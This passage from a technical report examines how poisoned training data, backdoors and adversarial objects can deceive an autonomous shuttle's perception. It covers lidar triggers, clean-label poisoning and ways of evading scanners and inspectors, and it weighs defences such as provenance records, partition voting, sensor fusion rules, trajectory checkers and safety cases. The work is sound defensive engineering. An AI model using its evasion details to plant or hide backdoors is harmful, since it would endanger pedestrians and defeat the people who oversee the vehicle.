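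The rows show that an attacker may need only a few per cent of the data, and sometimes much less. They measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models by vulnerability. Physical evidence is more mixed. Chaturvedi and colleagues report 93.5% success against lidar detectors, using a trigger coated with titanium dioxide, a cheap white pigment that reflects laser light well. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones as the trigger and succeeded on 57% of 100 images from closed roads, a lower rate than in simulation.

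Attackers have a reason to poison as little data as possible. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), where the trigger is the way nearby vehicles move, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 10% towards 40% made the trigger more effective but also made the model drive worse without it, which a developer might notice.

### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

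Validation measures average performance, and hardly any of the test images will contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a yellow umbrella, which one pedestrian in 10,000 carries. A test set with 20,000 pedestrians will contain about two of them. If the model misses both, its detection rate falls by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would investigate.

Poisoning can even improve a model's scores. In the delivery-rider experiment, the poisoned models predicted ordinary scenes slightly better than the clean one did and planned slightly more accurate paths. Wang and colleagues also found that most of their model's scores on normal tasks rose. A rule that rejects a model when its performance drops would have passed all of these models.

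The test set may be poisoned too, because developers often take it from the same dataset as the training data. If the attacker has labelled people under yellow umbrellas as "empty road" throughout that dataset, the test set will contain the same false labels, and the model will be scored as correct when it misses those people. The shuttle's developers can avoid this by having a separate team collect the test images and a different company label them.

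Tests with unusual objects might expose a backdoor, because objects similar to the trigger can also activate it. The delivery-rider backdoor also activated for 24.6% of riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles. Testers who tried many kinds of rider might therefore find an unexplained weakness without guessing the exact trigger. An attacker can make this less likely by adding training examples that nearly match the trigger but have normal outcomes, as *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks* did.

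### How many images an inspector has to check

The developers could look through the training data itself. If it contains *N* images, *m* of them poisoned, and an inspector checks *n* at random and recognises a share *d* of the poisoned ones they see, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

*P* = 1 − e^(−*mnd*/*N*)

If 100 of a million training images are poisoned, an inspector who checks 10,000 at random and recognises every poisoned image has a 63% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 30,000. If the inspector recognises only one poisoned image in ten, checking 10,000 gives only about a 10% chance of finding one.

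The probability *d* that an inspector recognises a poisoned image depends on the attack. An inspector can see that a picture labelled "empty road" has a person in it. In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so the inspector would have to find something suspicious about the image itself, such as an object on the roof of a car. For such images *d* may be close to zero, and checking more of them would achieve very little. The developers can measure *d* by secretly adding their own poisoned images to the inspection queue, counting how many the inspectors report, and then removing all the added images.

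Inspection works much better when the attacker needs many images. If the attacker must poison 5,000 of a million images (0.5%), an inspector who checks 10,000 of the million and recognises one poisoned image in ten will almost certainly find some.

It also helps to know where images came from. Suppose the 100 poisoned images all passed through one contractor, who labelled 50,000 images. If the developers checked 10,000 of that contractor's images, instead of 10,000 from the whole dataset, their sample would almost certainly include some poisoned ones. They only gain this advantage if they already have a reason to suspect the contractor, so they should check the least trusted sources most heavily.

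### Controls on data and suppliers

The shuttle's developers have several controls available, and each leaves a gap.

| Control | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Show who recorded, labelled and changed each image | An honest recording of a staged scene |
| Signed datasets | Reveal any change made after signing | Poison that was there before |
| Access control | Stops one person changing labels alone | Two people working together |
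| Supplier requirements | Make suppliers disclose their sources and accept checks | Correctly labelled poison |
| Backdoor scanning | Searches the trained model for hidden triggers | Triggers the scanner doesn't look for |
| Retraining | Can remove a backdoor that came with a pre-trained model | Poison still in the data |

Developers sign a dataset by calculating a short digital fingerprint of every file and signing the list of fingerprints with a secret key. The training software recalculates the fingerprints and stops if any differ. The signature proves that the data hasn't changed since somebody approved it, so its value depends on how carefully that person checked the data.

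Provenance records are most useful once someone has found bad data. If an inspector finds an image of a pedestrian labelled "empty road", the developers can use the records to trace who labelled it and which other images that person handled, then remove all of those images and retrain. Without records, they would have to search the whole dataset or throw it away.

A supplier contract could let the developers send some of the same images to a second labelling company and compare the labels. Disagreements would reveal carelessness and most tampering. The supplier must not know which images are duplicates, or a dishonest employee could avoid tampering with those.

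A common type of scanner looks for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same wrong answer. This suits a sticker much better than a delivery rider moving through four frames, and a trigger that consists of how other vehicles drive may have no fixed pattern in the image. Gu and colleagues found groups of artificial neurons that responded only to their sticker by comparing clean and stickered images, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned.

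Retraining is only reliable if it starts again from data that the developers trust. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model read 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the old trigger, so the backdoor had weakened but survived. Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor to a trustworthy model. Parsons and Li did this to a published detector that had worked normally, so a small batch of new fleet recordings needs the same controls as the original dataset.

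### A vote among separately trained models

None of these controls guarantees a limit on the damage if some poisoned images get through. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer such a guarantee for classifiers. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate a number from each training image, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the image to one of *k* parts. Since the number depends only on that image, an attacker can't move other images around by adding new ones.
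2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new image to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training image changes one part, so it can change only one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them narrows by two. Suppose 250 models cast 170 votes for "pedestrian", 60 for the runner-up and 20 for other classes. The gap is 110, so an attacker has to change at least 55 votes to force a tie. Adding or removing up to 54 images therefore can't change the result, and neither can 55 if ties go to "pedestrian".

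Altering an image counts as two changes, because the original leaves one part and the altered version may join another. The same vote therefore withstands 27 altered images, whichever images the attacker chooses and however the attacker alters them, including by giving them wrong labels.

This method reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table gives the results for small photographs of ten kinds of object and for German traffic signs. The fourth column gives the number of added or removed training images that the vote is guaranteed to withstand for at least half of the test images.

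| Images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Accuracy of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 56.39% |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 35.17% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 35.64% |

Adding models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models. In these tests, though, going beyond 50 models made each one so inaccurate that the votes became closer and the guarantee shrank. The 170 to 60 vote is therefore much more decisive than the typical vote among 250 models in the photograph test. Training took only 0.58 minutes per model, or about two and a half hours for all 250 on one graphics processor. Running the models is the greater burden for a vehicle, because at ten frames a second the shuttle would need 2,500 model runs every second.

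The shuttle's developers might lose less accuracy, because splitting a million images among 250 models would give each one 4,000, compared with 200 in the photograph test. The guarantee would still be small for a dataset of that size, covering at most 125 added images or 62 altered ones, while poisoning 0.5% of the images would mean altering 5,000. The method combines labels by vote, so the developers would also need a way to combine the boxes that detectors draw.

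According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not work on models trained without poisoned data. If a trigger such as a yellow umbrella also causes errors in models trained on clean data, the vote won't help.

Later work suggests limited room for improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each image in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this method and the earlier one are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

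In Levine and Feizi's version for label tampering, every model learns general features from all the images without labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. With 250 models, the vote on the photographs was 90.33% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 124 changed labels. This version assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it wouldn't protect against staged scenes. It could suit developers who sign each recording as it leaves the vehicle and then send it to a contractor for labelling.

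### Data under ISO/PAS 8800 and the rules for software tools

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers should specify and check a dataset much as they would a component. According to the contents list in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the standard's clause on data follows a life cycle from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The safety analysis takes up about six pages and verification about one. ISO's summary of the final draft describes the subject as data quality and completeness.

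For the shuttle, a dataset safety analysis would look for faults in the data that could make the model miss a pedestrian, such as too few pictures taken at night. The analysis can easily cover poisoning, because a deliberately wrong label does the same harm as an accidental one. But the clause has no heading on provenance or suppliers, so a team could plausibly work through the life cycle considering only accidental faults.

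A separate clause of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI frameworks and software tools, a subject ISO 26262 has covered for longer. Under ISO 26262, a team asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely the team is to catch the problem. The answers determine the tool's confidence level, from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, the team can cite the tool's record in use, evaluate the supplier's development process, test the tool, or choose one developed to a safety standard.

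Five years of accurate labels are good evidence that a labelling contractor is careful, but much weaker evidence that nobody there has taken a bribe, since a backdoor may need only a few false labels and does nothing until the trigger appears. Testing has a similar limit. A tool with an accidental fault should fail no less often under test than in use, but an attacker can design a tool to behave correctly when someone is likely to be checking it.

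The ISO 26262 procedure is therefore designed for faulty tools, not hostile suppliers, and nothing in the structure of ISO/PAS 8800 suggests that its data clause goes further. ISO/SAE 21434 comes closer, because it requires customers to consider a supplier's cybersecurity capability and agree on who is responsible for what, but it mostly assumes that the supplier is trying to cooperate. The shuttle's developers would have to cover hostile suppliers themselves, by listing the training images, labels and pre-trained models as assets in the threat analysis and writing a threat scenario for each entry point, including a dishonest supplier.

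They could still borrow the tool procedure's question about detection and ask, for each supplier, which of their checks would catch 100 deliberately altered images. Duplicate labelling might catch false labels. There may well be no check that would catch correctly labelled images of a staged scene, in which case the shuttle needs some way to avoid hitting the pedestrian even when the model has a backdoor.

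## Designing the system to contain a deceived component

Neither data checks nor attack tests can rule out every attack, so the shuttle's developers must assume that somebody will eventually deceive the pedestrian detector, and design the rest of the vehicle so that this alone doesn't cause a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They start from the traditional principles of safety assurance, which require a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, and consider this infeasible for machine learning. They want designers to trust learned components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.

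Engineers designed most of these guards to handle broken parts and software errors, so the shuttle's developers have to reassess each one against an attacker who knows how the guard works.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 allows *ASIL decomposition*, in which engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower ASILs. Each must be enough to meet the safety goal by itself, and the elements that implement them must be sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. The shuttle's developers might assign "detect any person in the path in time to brake" to both a camera channel and a lidar channel, and develop each to ASIL B. Decomposition is attractive here because the ASIL D methods suit a learned detector poorly.

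*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements keep the original ASIL if the elements are not independent enough. Engineers check independence with a dependent failure analysis. According to exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, which works from the 2011 edition, this analysis determines whether a single event or cause could defeat both elements and violate a safety goal. *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of anonymous engineering notes, divides the analysis into possible causes, the ways each could reach both elements, and countermeasures, such as writing the two channels in different programming languages and buying them from different suppliers. These two measures make it less likely that both channels will contain the same coding mistake, but they don't help if both sensors observe the same deceptive object.

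This is easy to overlook because Part 9 of the standard, which covers decomposition and dependent failures, "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems (ISO, 2018). A detector that works as built and still misses a pedestrian has a performance problem. A team could therefore list the shared power supply, clock and compiler, find them all acceptable, and never consider an attack such as a poster. The shuttle's developers should add every attack in their threat model to the list of possible causes.

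Whether two channels are independent also depends on the attack. A roadside poster that uses colours and patterns to hide a pedestrian from the camera will probably not affect the lidar, which measures shapes. Two neural networks that share a camera are much less independent, because attacks often transfer from one network to another, as *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (2018) notes. Some objects deceive different kinds of sensor at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 2021 work by Cao and colleagues in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-lidar fusion detector tested.

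Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to build the split into a single large network. Each sensor has its own encoder, and the network merges the encoders' outputs into a shared representation. They compare the separate encoders to the independent elements that ISO 26262 requires. But in the implementation they describe, software converts the lidar points into a depth image aligned with the camera image, and one vision transformer processes the two together. An error in the alignment or the transformer could therefore affect both sensors. They leave verifying independence to future work, so the design does not yet justify a lower ASIL for either part.

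The developers can test whether the two channels fail independently under attack by having the attack team design objects to defeat both at once, then measuring how often both fail on the same approach. They can't get that figure by multiplying the two separate failure rates.

### What the TIGARS project found

TIGARS, the project behind the golf-cart hazard study described earlier, gives the best practical account of these problems. Bloomfield and colleagues present data from two studies of conventional programs, in which a diverse pair typically failed ten to a hundred times less often than a single program. In the earlier two-channel example, where each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 demands, an improvement of that size would leave 20 to 200 missed pedestrians a year across the fleet, compared with 0.2 if the channels failed independently. The shuttle might do better, because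 a camera and a lidar differ more than two programs written for the same task, but the programs in those studies were not under attack.

Strigini (2021) considers diverse sensors and separate safety systems essential, but warns that it is hard to determine how much they help. The benefit of a second channel depends on how much its failure regions (the situations in which it usually fails) overlap with those of the first.

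Retraining can change that overlap. The TIGARS team retrained a network that classified computer-network sessions as clean or hostile, and its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it now misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right, which were nearly half of its roughly 1,700 remaining errors. The team calls these *regression faults*. A retrained version of the shuttle's camera model could likewise score better on average but stop detecting some pedestrians that the lidar misses, so the developers would have to repeat the joint tests after every retraining.

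The golf cart also showed that two channels can't settle a disagreement by voting. When the lidar and stereo camera measured different distances, the design gave more weight to the lidar and used the camera as a check. An attacker who could shift the lidar measurement would then have deceived the sensor with more weight.

The lidar was also supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. According to the lidar log, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did. The blind-spot problem did not appear in the project's fully virtual simulation, so developers shouldn't rely on simulation alone to approve a safety monitor.

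Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019) that they did not know whether defence in depth was practicable for learned systems. A year later the project recommended it, with sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels and safety monitors to reduce the trust placed in learned components. Bloomfield and colleagues also warned that extra channels make a vehicle more complex and may give attackers more targets. The cart tests covered normal operation, failures, performance limits and misuse, so they don't show how much diversity helps against an attack.

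### Choosing a rule for combining sensors

Suppose attacks fool the shuttle's camera 30% of the time and, independently, its lidar 20% of the time. These rates are the same whether the attacker is trying to hide an obstacle or create a false one. The developers must decide when the shuttle should accept that an obstacle exists.

If either sensor can report an obstacle on its own, an attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle, and this succeeds 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. Creating a false obstacle requires fooling only one sensor, and this succeeds 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44% of the time. If both sensors must agree, hiding an obstacle succeeds 44% of the time and creating a false one succeeds 6% of the time. The last row of the table adds a radar, which attacks fool 20% of the time.

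| Rule | Obstacle hidden | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor can report an obstacle | 6% | 44% |
| Both sensors must agree | 44% | 6% |
| Two of three sensors must agree | 14% | 14% |

With two sensors, the success rates of the two kinds of attack add up to 50% whichever rule is used, so the choice of rule only determines which kind is easier. Overlap between the sensors' weaknesses changes how that 50% is split. If every attack that fooled the lidar also fooled the camera, the "either" rule would let 30% of false-obstacle attacks succeed and 20% of hiding attacks, more than three times as many as before.

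The better rule depends on how often each attack happens and how much harm it does. Suppose people try to hide a pedestrian ten times a year and create a false obstacle 1,000 times a year. The "either" rule does less harm overall as long as one collision with a pedestrian is worse than 100 unnecessary emergency stops. Most operators would probably agree that it is, since most emergency stops hurt nobody. That would be harder to accept if false obstacles outnumbered attempts to hide a pedestrian by 100,000 to one.

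#### Tests of learned fusion

Learned fusion software usually learns how much weight to give each sensor instead of following a fixed rule, and it can end up relying almost entirely on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, using simulated attacks on recorded driving data that altered one sensor at a time. The table shows results for CRN, which detects objects, and Cam&mmWave, which estimates distances. Each change is relative to the model's result without an attack.

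| Attack | CRN detection score | Cam&mmWave average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vertical blur in the camera image | Down 25% | Up 412% |
| 70% of radar points removed | Down 3% | Up 3% |
| 50% more radar points, all false | Down 7% | Up 2% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | Down 8% | Up 13% |

The models resist radar attacks largely because they make little use of the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that the object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. If the camera misses a pedestrian, radar points from that person may never affect the result. An attacker who wants to hide someone from a vehicle with this design may therefore have to fool only the camera.

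The 25% fall may also understate the problem, because the researchers blurred only the front camera, one of six in the dataset. If the score covered all six, the loss in front of the vehicle was probably larger. But heavy blur is a crude attack that a vehicle might detect easily. The researchers recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other and switching away from a badly degraded one, but they tested existing fusion models, not these remedies.

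In the coordinated attack from *Cross-Modal Phantom*, the target system detected matching false objects in 342 of 400 scenes, including 166 of 200 false pedestrians. This is limited evidence about fusion because PointPillars, the network that produced the final detections, normally takes only lidar points, so the false lidar data may have caused most of these detections. The false pedestrians also had an average confidence of only 0.56, just above the 0.5 threshold for counting an attack as successful. A stricter threshold would have rejected many of them, but also some real pedestrians.

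Few other tests are available. *SoK* reviewed 48 studies, of which only seven attacked sensor fusion and only 15 included real-world tests. It also found that researchers who successfully attack a single sensor often suggest fusion as the remedy without testing whether it stops their attack. An assessor should therefore ask for results from the shuttle's own fusion software, with each sensor attacked separately and then both together.

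### Plausibility checks and detectors of abnormal inputs

A plausibility check compares the perception software's output with what is physically possible. A pedestrian can't run at 100 km/h, and a car shouldn't vanish from an open road. These checks take little computation and catch many sensor faults, but an attacker can keep the false output plausible. The frustum attack, for example, leaves a real car in view and moves its estimated position by only a few metres.

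A simple consistency check between sensors can be dangerous. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which examines mirror attacks on lidar, gives the example of a real obstacle that the lidar detects at night but the camera misses. If the software required the camera to confirm the obstacle, the vehicle would discard a correct detection. The researchers also fitted a thermal camera to their test vehicle, because a false object created by a mirror has no heat of its own. On the shuttle, such a camera could help confirm that a person is present, but it shouldn't be able to dismiss an obstacle, since a cold concrete block might look much like the background.

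Developers can also train a separate detector to recognise adversarial patterns in the camera image, but it would need an extremely low false-alarm rate. Each shuttle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 frames would mean 3.6 an hour per shuttle, or 72 million a year across the fleet. If false alarms occurred independently, limiting each shuttle to one every 100 hours would require a rate of one in 3.6 million frames. In practice they would probably come in bursts, because one odd shop window can affect many frames in a row.

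Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected. An attacker who has the shuttle's software can also search for a pattern that evades the detector, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier. An alarm is therefore a good reason to slow down and rely more on the lidar, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the image is safe to trust.

### Checking the planned path

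A *trajectory checker* is a conventional program that examines each path the planner proposes and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule. For the shuttle, the rule might require that it can always stop before reaching the nearest object in its path. Engineers can review the checker line by line, and may be able to prove that it never approves a path that breaks the rule. The checker protects against a badly trained or poisoned planner because the check doesn't depend on how the planner chose the path.

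The guarantee covers only the objects given to the checker. If the checker uses the same object list as the planner, and a poster has caused the perception system to leave a pedestrian off that list, the checker will approve driving at 50 km/h straight towards the pedestrian, with a proof that is valid for the listed objects. The checker therefore needs another source of information about obstacles.

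*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety layer that checks a learned obstacle detector. The safety layer uses a conventional program to separate lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles, and compares the result with the detector's output. If the detector has missed something the vehicle could hit, the safety layer takes corrective action. The program does not identify what the obstacle is, because the vehicle has to avoid hitting it in any case.

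The program works upwards through the laser beams and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. With the example settings, it marks an obstacle wherever that slope changes by more than 10°. Suppose two beams hit an upright person on flat ground. The slope is 0° along the ground, some angle α between the last ground point and the first point on the person, and 90° between the two points on the person. The changes are therefore α and 90° − α. These add to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, and the program always marks the person.

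This gives the developers a limit they can check. If the shuttle's lidar spread 64 beams evenly over 20°, neighbouring beams would be about 33 cm apart at 60 m, so at least two would hit anyone taller than about 67 cm. The program was not trained on data, so poisoned images can't give it a backdoor, and a yellow umbrella would not affect it.

However, the proof assumes that every beam hitting a solid object produces a usable return. Bansal and colleagues list smoke, fog and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces as exceptions, and they exclude lidar spoofing. The guarantee can therefore fail when the obstacle is a mirror, even though the proof is valid. They also estimate that haze can cut a lidar's range to a tenth, which would reduce a range of 75 m to 7.5 m. The shuttle could stop within that distance only at speeds of about 25 km/h or less.

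The developers could make the checker more cautious by having it treat the road as free only where the lidar has measured it, and limit the shuttle to a speed from which it can stop within the measured stretch. Blinding the lidar would then slow the shuttle instead of hiding a pedestrian. This works less well against a mirror, because a reflected beam can produce a believable point farther away.

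#### End-to-end and vision-language models

A network that goes straight from images to a path may have no object list to compare with the lidar. The checker can still block a path into a solid object, but it may find the problem later than it would with a list. If the network proposes a path for the next two seconds at 50 km/h, the path is 28 m long, so a pedestrian standing farther away isn't on it yet. By the time the path reaches the pedestrian, the shuttle has only 5 m left before it must start braking. With an object list, the checker could have noticed at up to 60 m that the pedestrian was missing from the list. Developers can reduce this problem by having the checker extend the path. Some end-to-end networks also output an object list, but the chosen path might not depend on it.

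A vision-language model can generate an explanation of its decision, but the checker can't rely on it, because the attacker's sign in the printed-sign tests described earlier influenced the explanation too. Mixing inputs can also create new routes for an attack. The design by Kirchner and colleagues processes navigation and entertainment requests together with the sensor data, so its developers would need to check whether a request could influence driving.

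A lidar-based checker would reject an instruction to drive into a wall but approve one to turn into an empty side street, because nothing is in the way. It also can't read a stop sign. For a shuttle on fixed routes, the developers could store the position of every permanent stop sign and have the checker require a stop at each one. The shuttle would then stop even if an attacker altered the sign, although temporary signs would remain a weakness.

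### When a safe stop is what the attacker wants

Most of these measures slow or stop the shuttle when something seems wrong. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the standard tacitly assumes that a vehicle becomes safe when it detects a fault and switches the function off. The paper points out that this doesn't work for automated vehicles, which have to keep operating. An attacker can exploit the same assumption, since a false obstacle, a strange pattern or a blinded lidar could be enough to stop the shuttle on a tram line.

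The TIGARS golf cart was particularly easy to stop because a single brake signal brought it to a complete halt before it could accelerate again. The cart sometimes sent that signal even without an attack, when an object was at a fixed, safe distance. The team proposed waiting for several signals in a row. For the shuttle, waiting for three frames instead of one would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 m at full speed. This would remove many random errors, but it wouldn't help much against a poster or mirror, which stays in view for far longer.

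A graded response is more useful. If only one sensor reports an obstacle at 60 m, the shuttle could brake gently at 2 m/s² until it reached 30 km/h. This would take about 31 m and leave 29 m to the obstacle. The shuttle can stop from 30 km/h in about 10 m, so it would have another two seconds to gather evidence. If one sensor still reported the obstacle, the shuttle would stop. Hiding an obstacle would be as hard as under the "either" rule, but most false obstacles would cause a gentle slowdown and a short stop instead of emergency braking. A false obstacle that first appeared 14 m ahead would still make the shuttle brake hard.

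The team also has to include unnecessary stops in its hazard analysis. It might rate "stops without cause on a tram line" as S3 for severity, E3 for exposure and C2 for controllability, because a tram driver can often brake in time. These add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. The team would then have an ASIL D goal to stop for people and an ASIL B goal not to stop in front of trams. Stopping on the tracks because of one weak camera alarm would still be a mistake if the lidar showed a clear road ahead and a tram was approaching, even though the goal to stop for people has the higher grade.

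One shuttle that stops for ten minutes without injuring anyone is a nuisance, but if a published pattern stopped hundreds at once, they could block ambulances across a city. A remote operator could look at the camera picture, recognise the poster and allow the shuttle to continue. The connection to that operator would also need protection, because an intruder who controlled it could order the shuttle to drive on when someone was in the way.

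The shuttle also needs a way to move somewhere safer after a sensor becomes unreliable. If the camera has been deceived, the fallback software could use the lidar to follow a stored route to the kerb at walking pace. It can't do this if the same attack has deceived the lidar, so the checker should make the shuttle wait before a tram line until the road beyond it is clear. A false obstacle that appeared during the wait would then hold the shuttle at the edge of the tracks instead of on them.

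## Writing one safety case that covers faults and attacks

By this stage the shuttle's developers have attack tests, records of where their training data came from, a lidar-based checker and a plan for stopping safely. An assessor can't tell from reports on these whether together they make the vehicle acceptably safe, so the developers have to explain why they do in the safety case. Their reasoning has to hold for attacks as well as faults.

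### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Most safety cases follow a model of reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the shuttle brakes in time for a person in its path". *Evidence* is what supports the claim, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. An *assumption* is a statement the argument relies on but does not show to be true, such as "mechanics keep the brakes in good repair". Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each, and usually draw the result as a tree.

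Teams tend to neglect the argument because the evidence can seem to support the claim without one. Suppose the shuttle detects the pedestrian on all of 3,000 test approaches. To conclude that it will do so in service, the developers must argue that the test approaches resemble those on its routes. That may be reasonable for ordinary streets, but an attacker will try to create an approach unlike any in the tests.

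### Revising a single case for security

One way to cover attacks is to revise the parts of an existing safety case that an attacker could undermine. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) did this in *Security-Informed Safety* with an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. They kept the same hazards but had to reconsider how likely each was to cause an accident. The table gives some of their changes, with an equivalent for the shuttle.

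| Part of the case | Change for attackers | Equivalent for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| The device works in its environment | State the threat model | The attacker has the perception software but cannot touch the vehicle |
| It will keep working | Add malicious events and expect defences to weaken | Somebody publishes a working poster |
| The delivered device matches the evaluated one | Examine the supply chain more closely | Each shuttle runs the model that the testers attacked |
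| The team has dealt with vulnerabilities | Include tools that add malicious code or hide findings | A labelling tool alters labels |
| No corresponding claim | Add one about confidentiality | Test reports do not reveal which posters came close to working |

They concluded that a significant part of the case would have to address security explicitly. They also expected it to be hard to show that the security risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test. Their example is only a skeleton, so it shows where a team would have to do more work but not how well the finished case would hold up.

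In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues start from a finished safety argument and ask at each level which claims and assumptions an attacker could make false. They use a fast-food coffee cup as their example to keep readers from thinking only about software. The original case assumed that the cup contained no toxic material, and relied on proper storage and a weekly check. These measures are adequate against damp and careless stacking, but not against somebody who opens a package and contaminates the cups.

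The first repair added claims about restricted access, vetted staff and tamper-proof packages beside the existing ones. This was simple, but it duplicated material and kept safety and security apart, which made conflicts between them harder to see. The second repair rewrote each claim to cover both accidents and malice. The weekly check became an inspection by at least two people for damage or tampering, with a record that nobody could alter.

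The method takes little work if the original case is good, because it directs attention to assumptions already written down. But it will miss an attack on anything the safety engineers never mentioned, and Bandur and colleagues say that it isn't a full security analysis. If the shuttle's safety case assumed, without saying so, that nobody arranges the street scene on purpose, a reviewer could read all of it and not think of the poster.

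### Keeping two cases in step

Johnson and Kelly think that a unified process is unrealistic for complex systems. Under their Safety-Security Assurance Framework, the safety and security teams each keep their own methods and argument. The teams agree on *synchronisation points*, at which they exchange specified information, and they link related items in their records. If the security team changes its entry for a vulnerability, the safety team has to review every hazard linked to it.

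They have practical reasons for this. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members can't attend every meeting. Several major security patches can also appear in less time than it takes to repeat a joint analysis. And safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may have good reason to keep information secret, because a complete safety argument can show an attacker the system's weaknesses.

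The main drawback is that the two cases can become inconsistent over time. Johnson (2021) still listed this as an open problem, along with how to account for an attacker's intent and how to know that the method is complete. There is also little evidence that the framework works. A partial evaluation in *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) found "some utility" in it for modelling relationships between safety and security and finding organisational gaps.

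*Security Informed Safety* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025), released in March, builds on the framework. The club, a British professional network, wrote this guidance because engineers had little help with structuring a joint safety and security argument. According to the club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the group was still working that year on how to evaluate risk and how to trade safety risks against security risks. In November, a British government *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reported that there had been no worked examples of integrating safety and human-factors work with the government's Secure by Design approach.

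For the shuttle, the choice can depend on the attack. The safety and security engineers should share one argument about the poster, because both make claims about the same detector on the same approach. They can make separate arguments about intruders on the network, where the security team has its own methods and may have to respond within days. The safety case would then contain a claim such as "no intruder can alter the object list", supported by the security case. The security team would have to tell the safety team whenever it stopped believing that claim.

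### Where attackers enter AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps a team build the part of the safety case for a learned component. It provides an argument template for each of six stages, which the team fills in with details of its own model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a stop-sign detector. The example does not include an attacker, so a team that wants to cover hostile inputs and poisoned data has to extend the argument at every stage.

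| Stage | What the team does | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the component's role, surroundings and safety requirements | The threat model and the results of the threat analysis |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable performance and robustness | A limit on how often an attack may succeed over a whole approach |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for the data and checks them | Origin, protection from tampering and tests for poisoning |
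| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, records its decisions and selects one | Checks on pre-trained models, training tools and access |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on separate data and sometimes proves properties | Adaptive attacks by an independent team |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the vehicle and plans monitoring | Attacks on the installed system, and signs that the threat model is out of date |

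Stages 2 and 3 need the most work. In the stop-sign example, the robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and signs that are up to half hidden. That range includes a sticker that hides a tenth of the sign, but randomly placed patches, like ordinary graffiti, are a poor test of how the detector handles a sticker designed to fool it. The detector must also find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 m. If testers pooled the frames from all their signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty in every frame, and an attacker needs it to miss only one sign.

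In stage 3 the team shows that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For accuracy, the example relies on trained labelling staff and random checks of the boxes they draw, which are meant to prevent honest mistakes. With a fifth heading, the team would also have to provide evidence of the data's origin and integrity.

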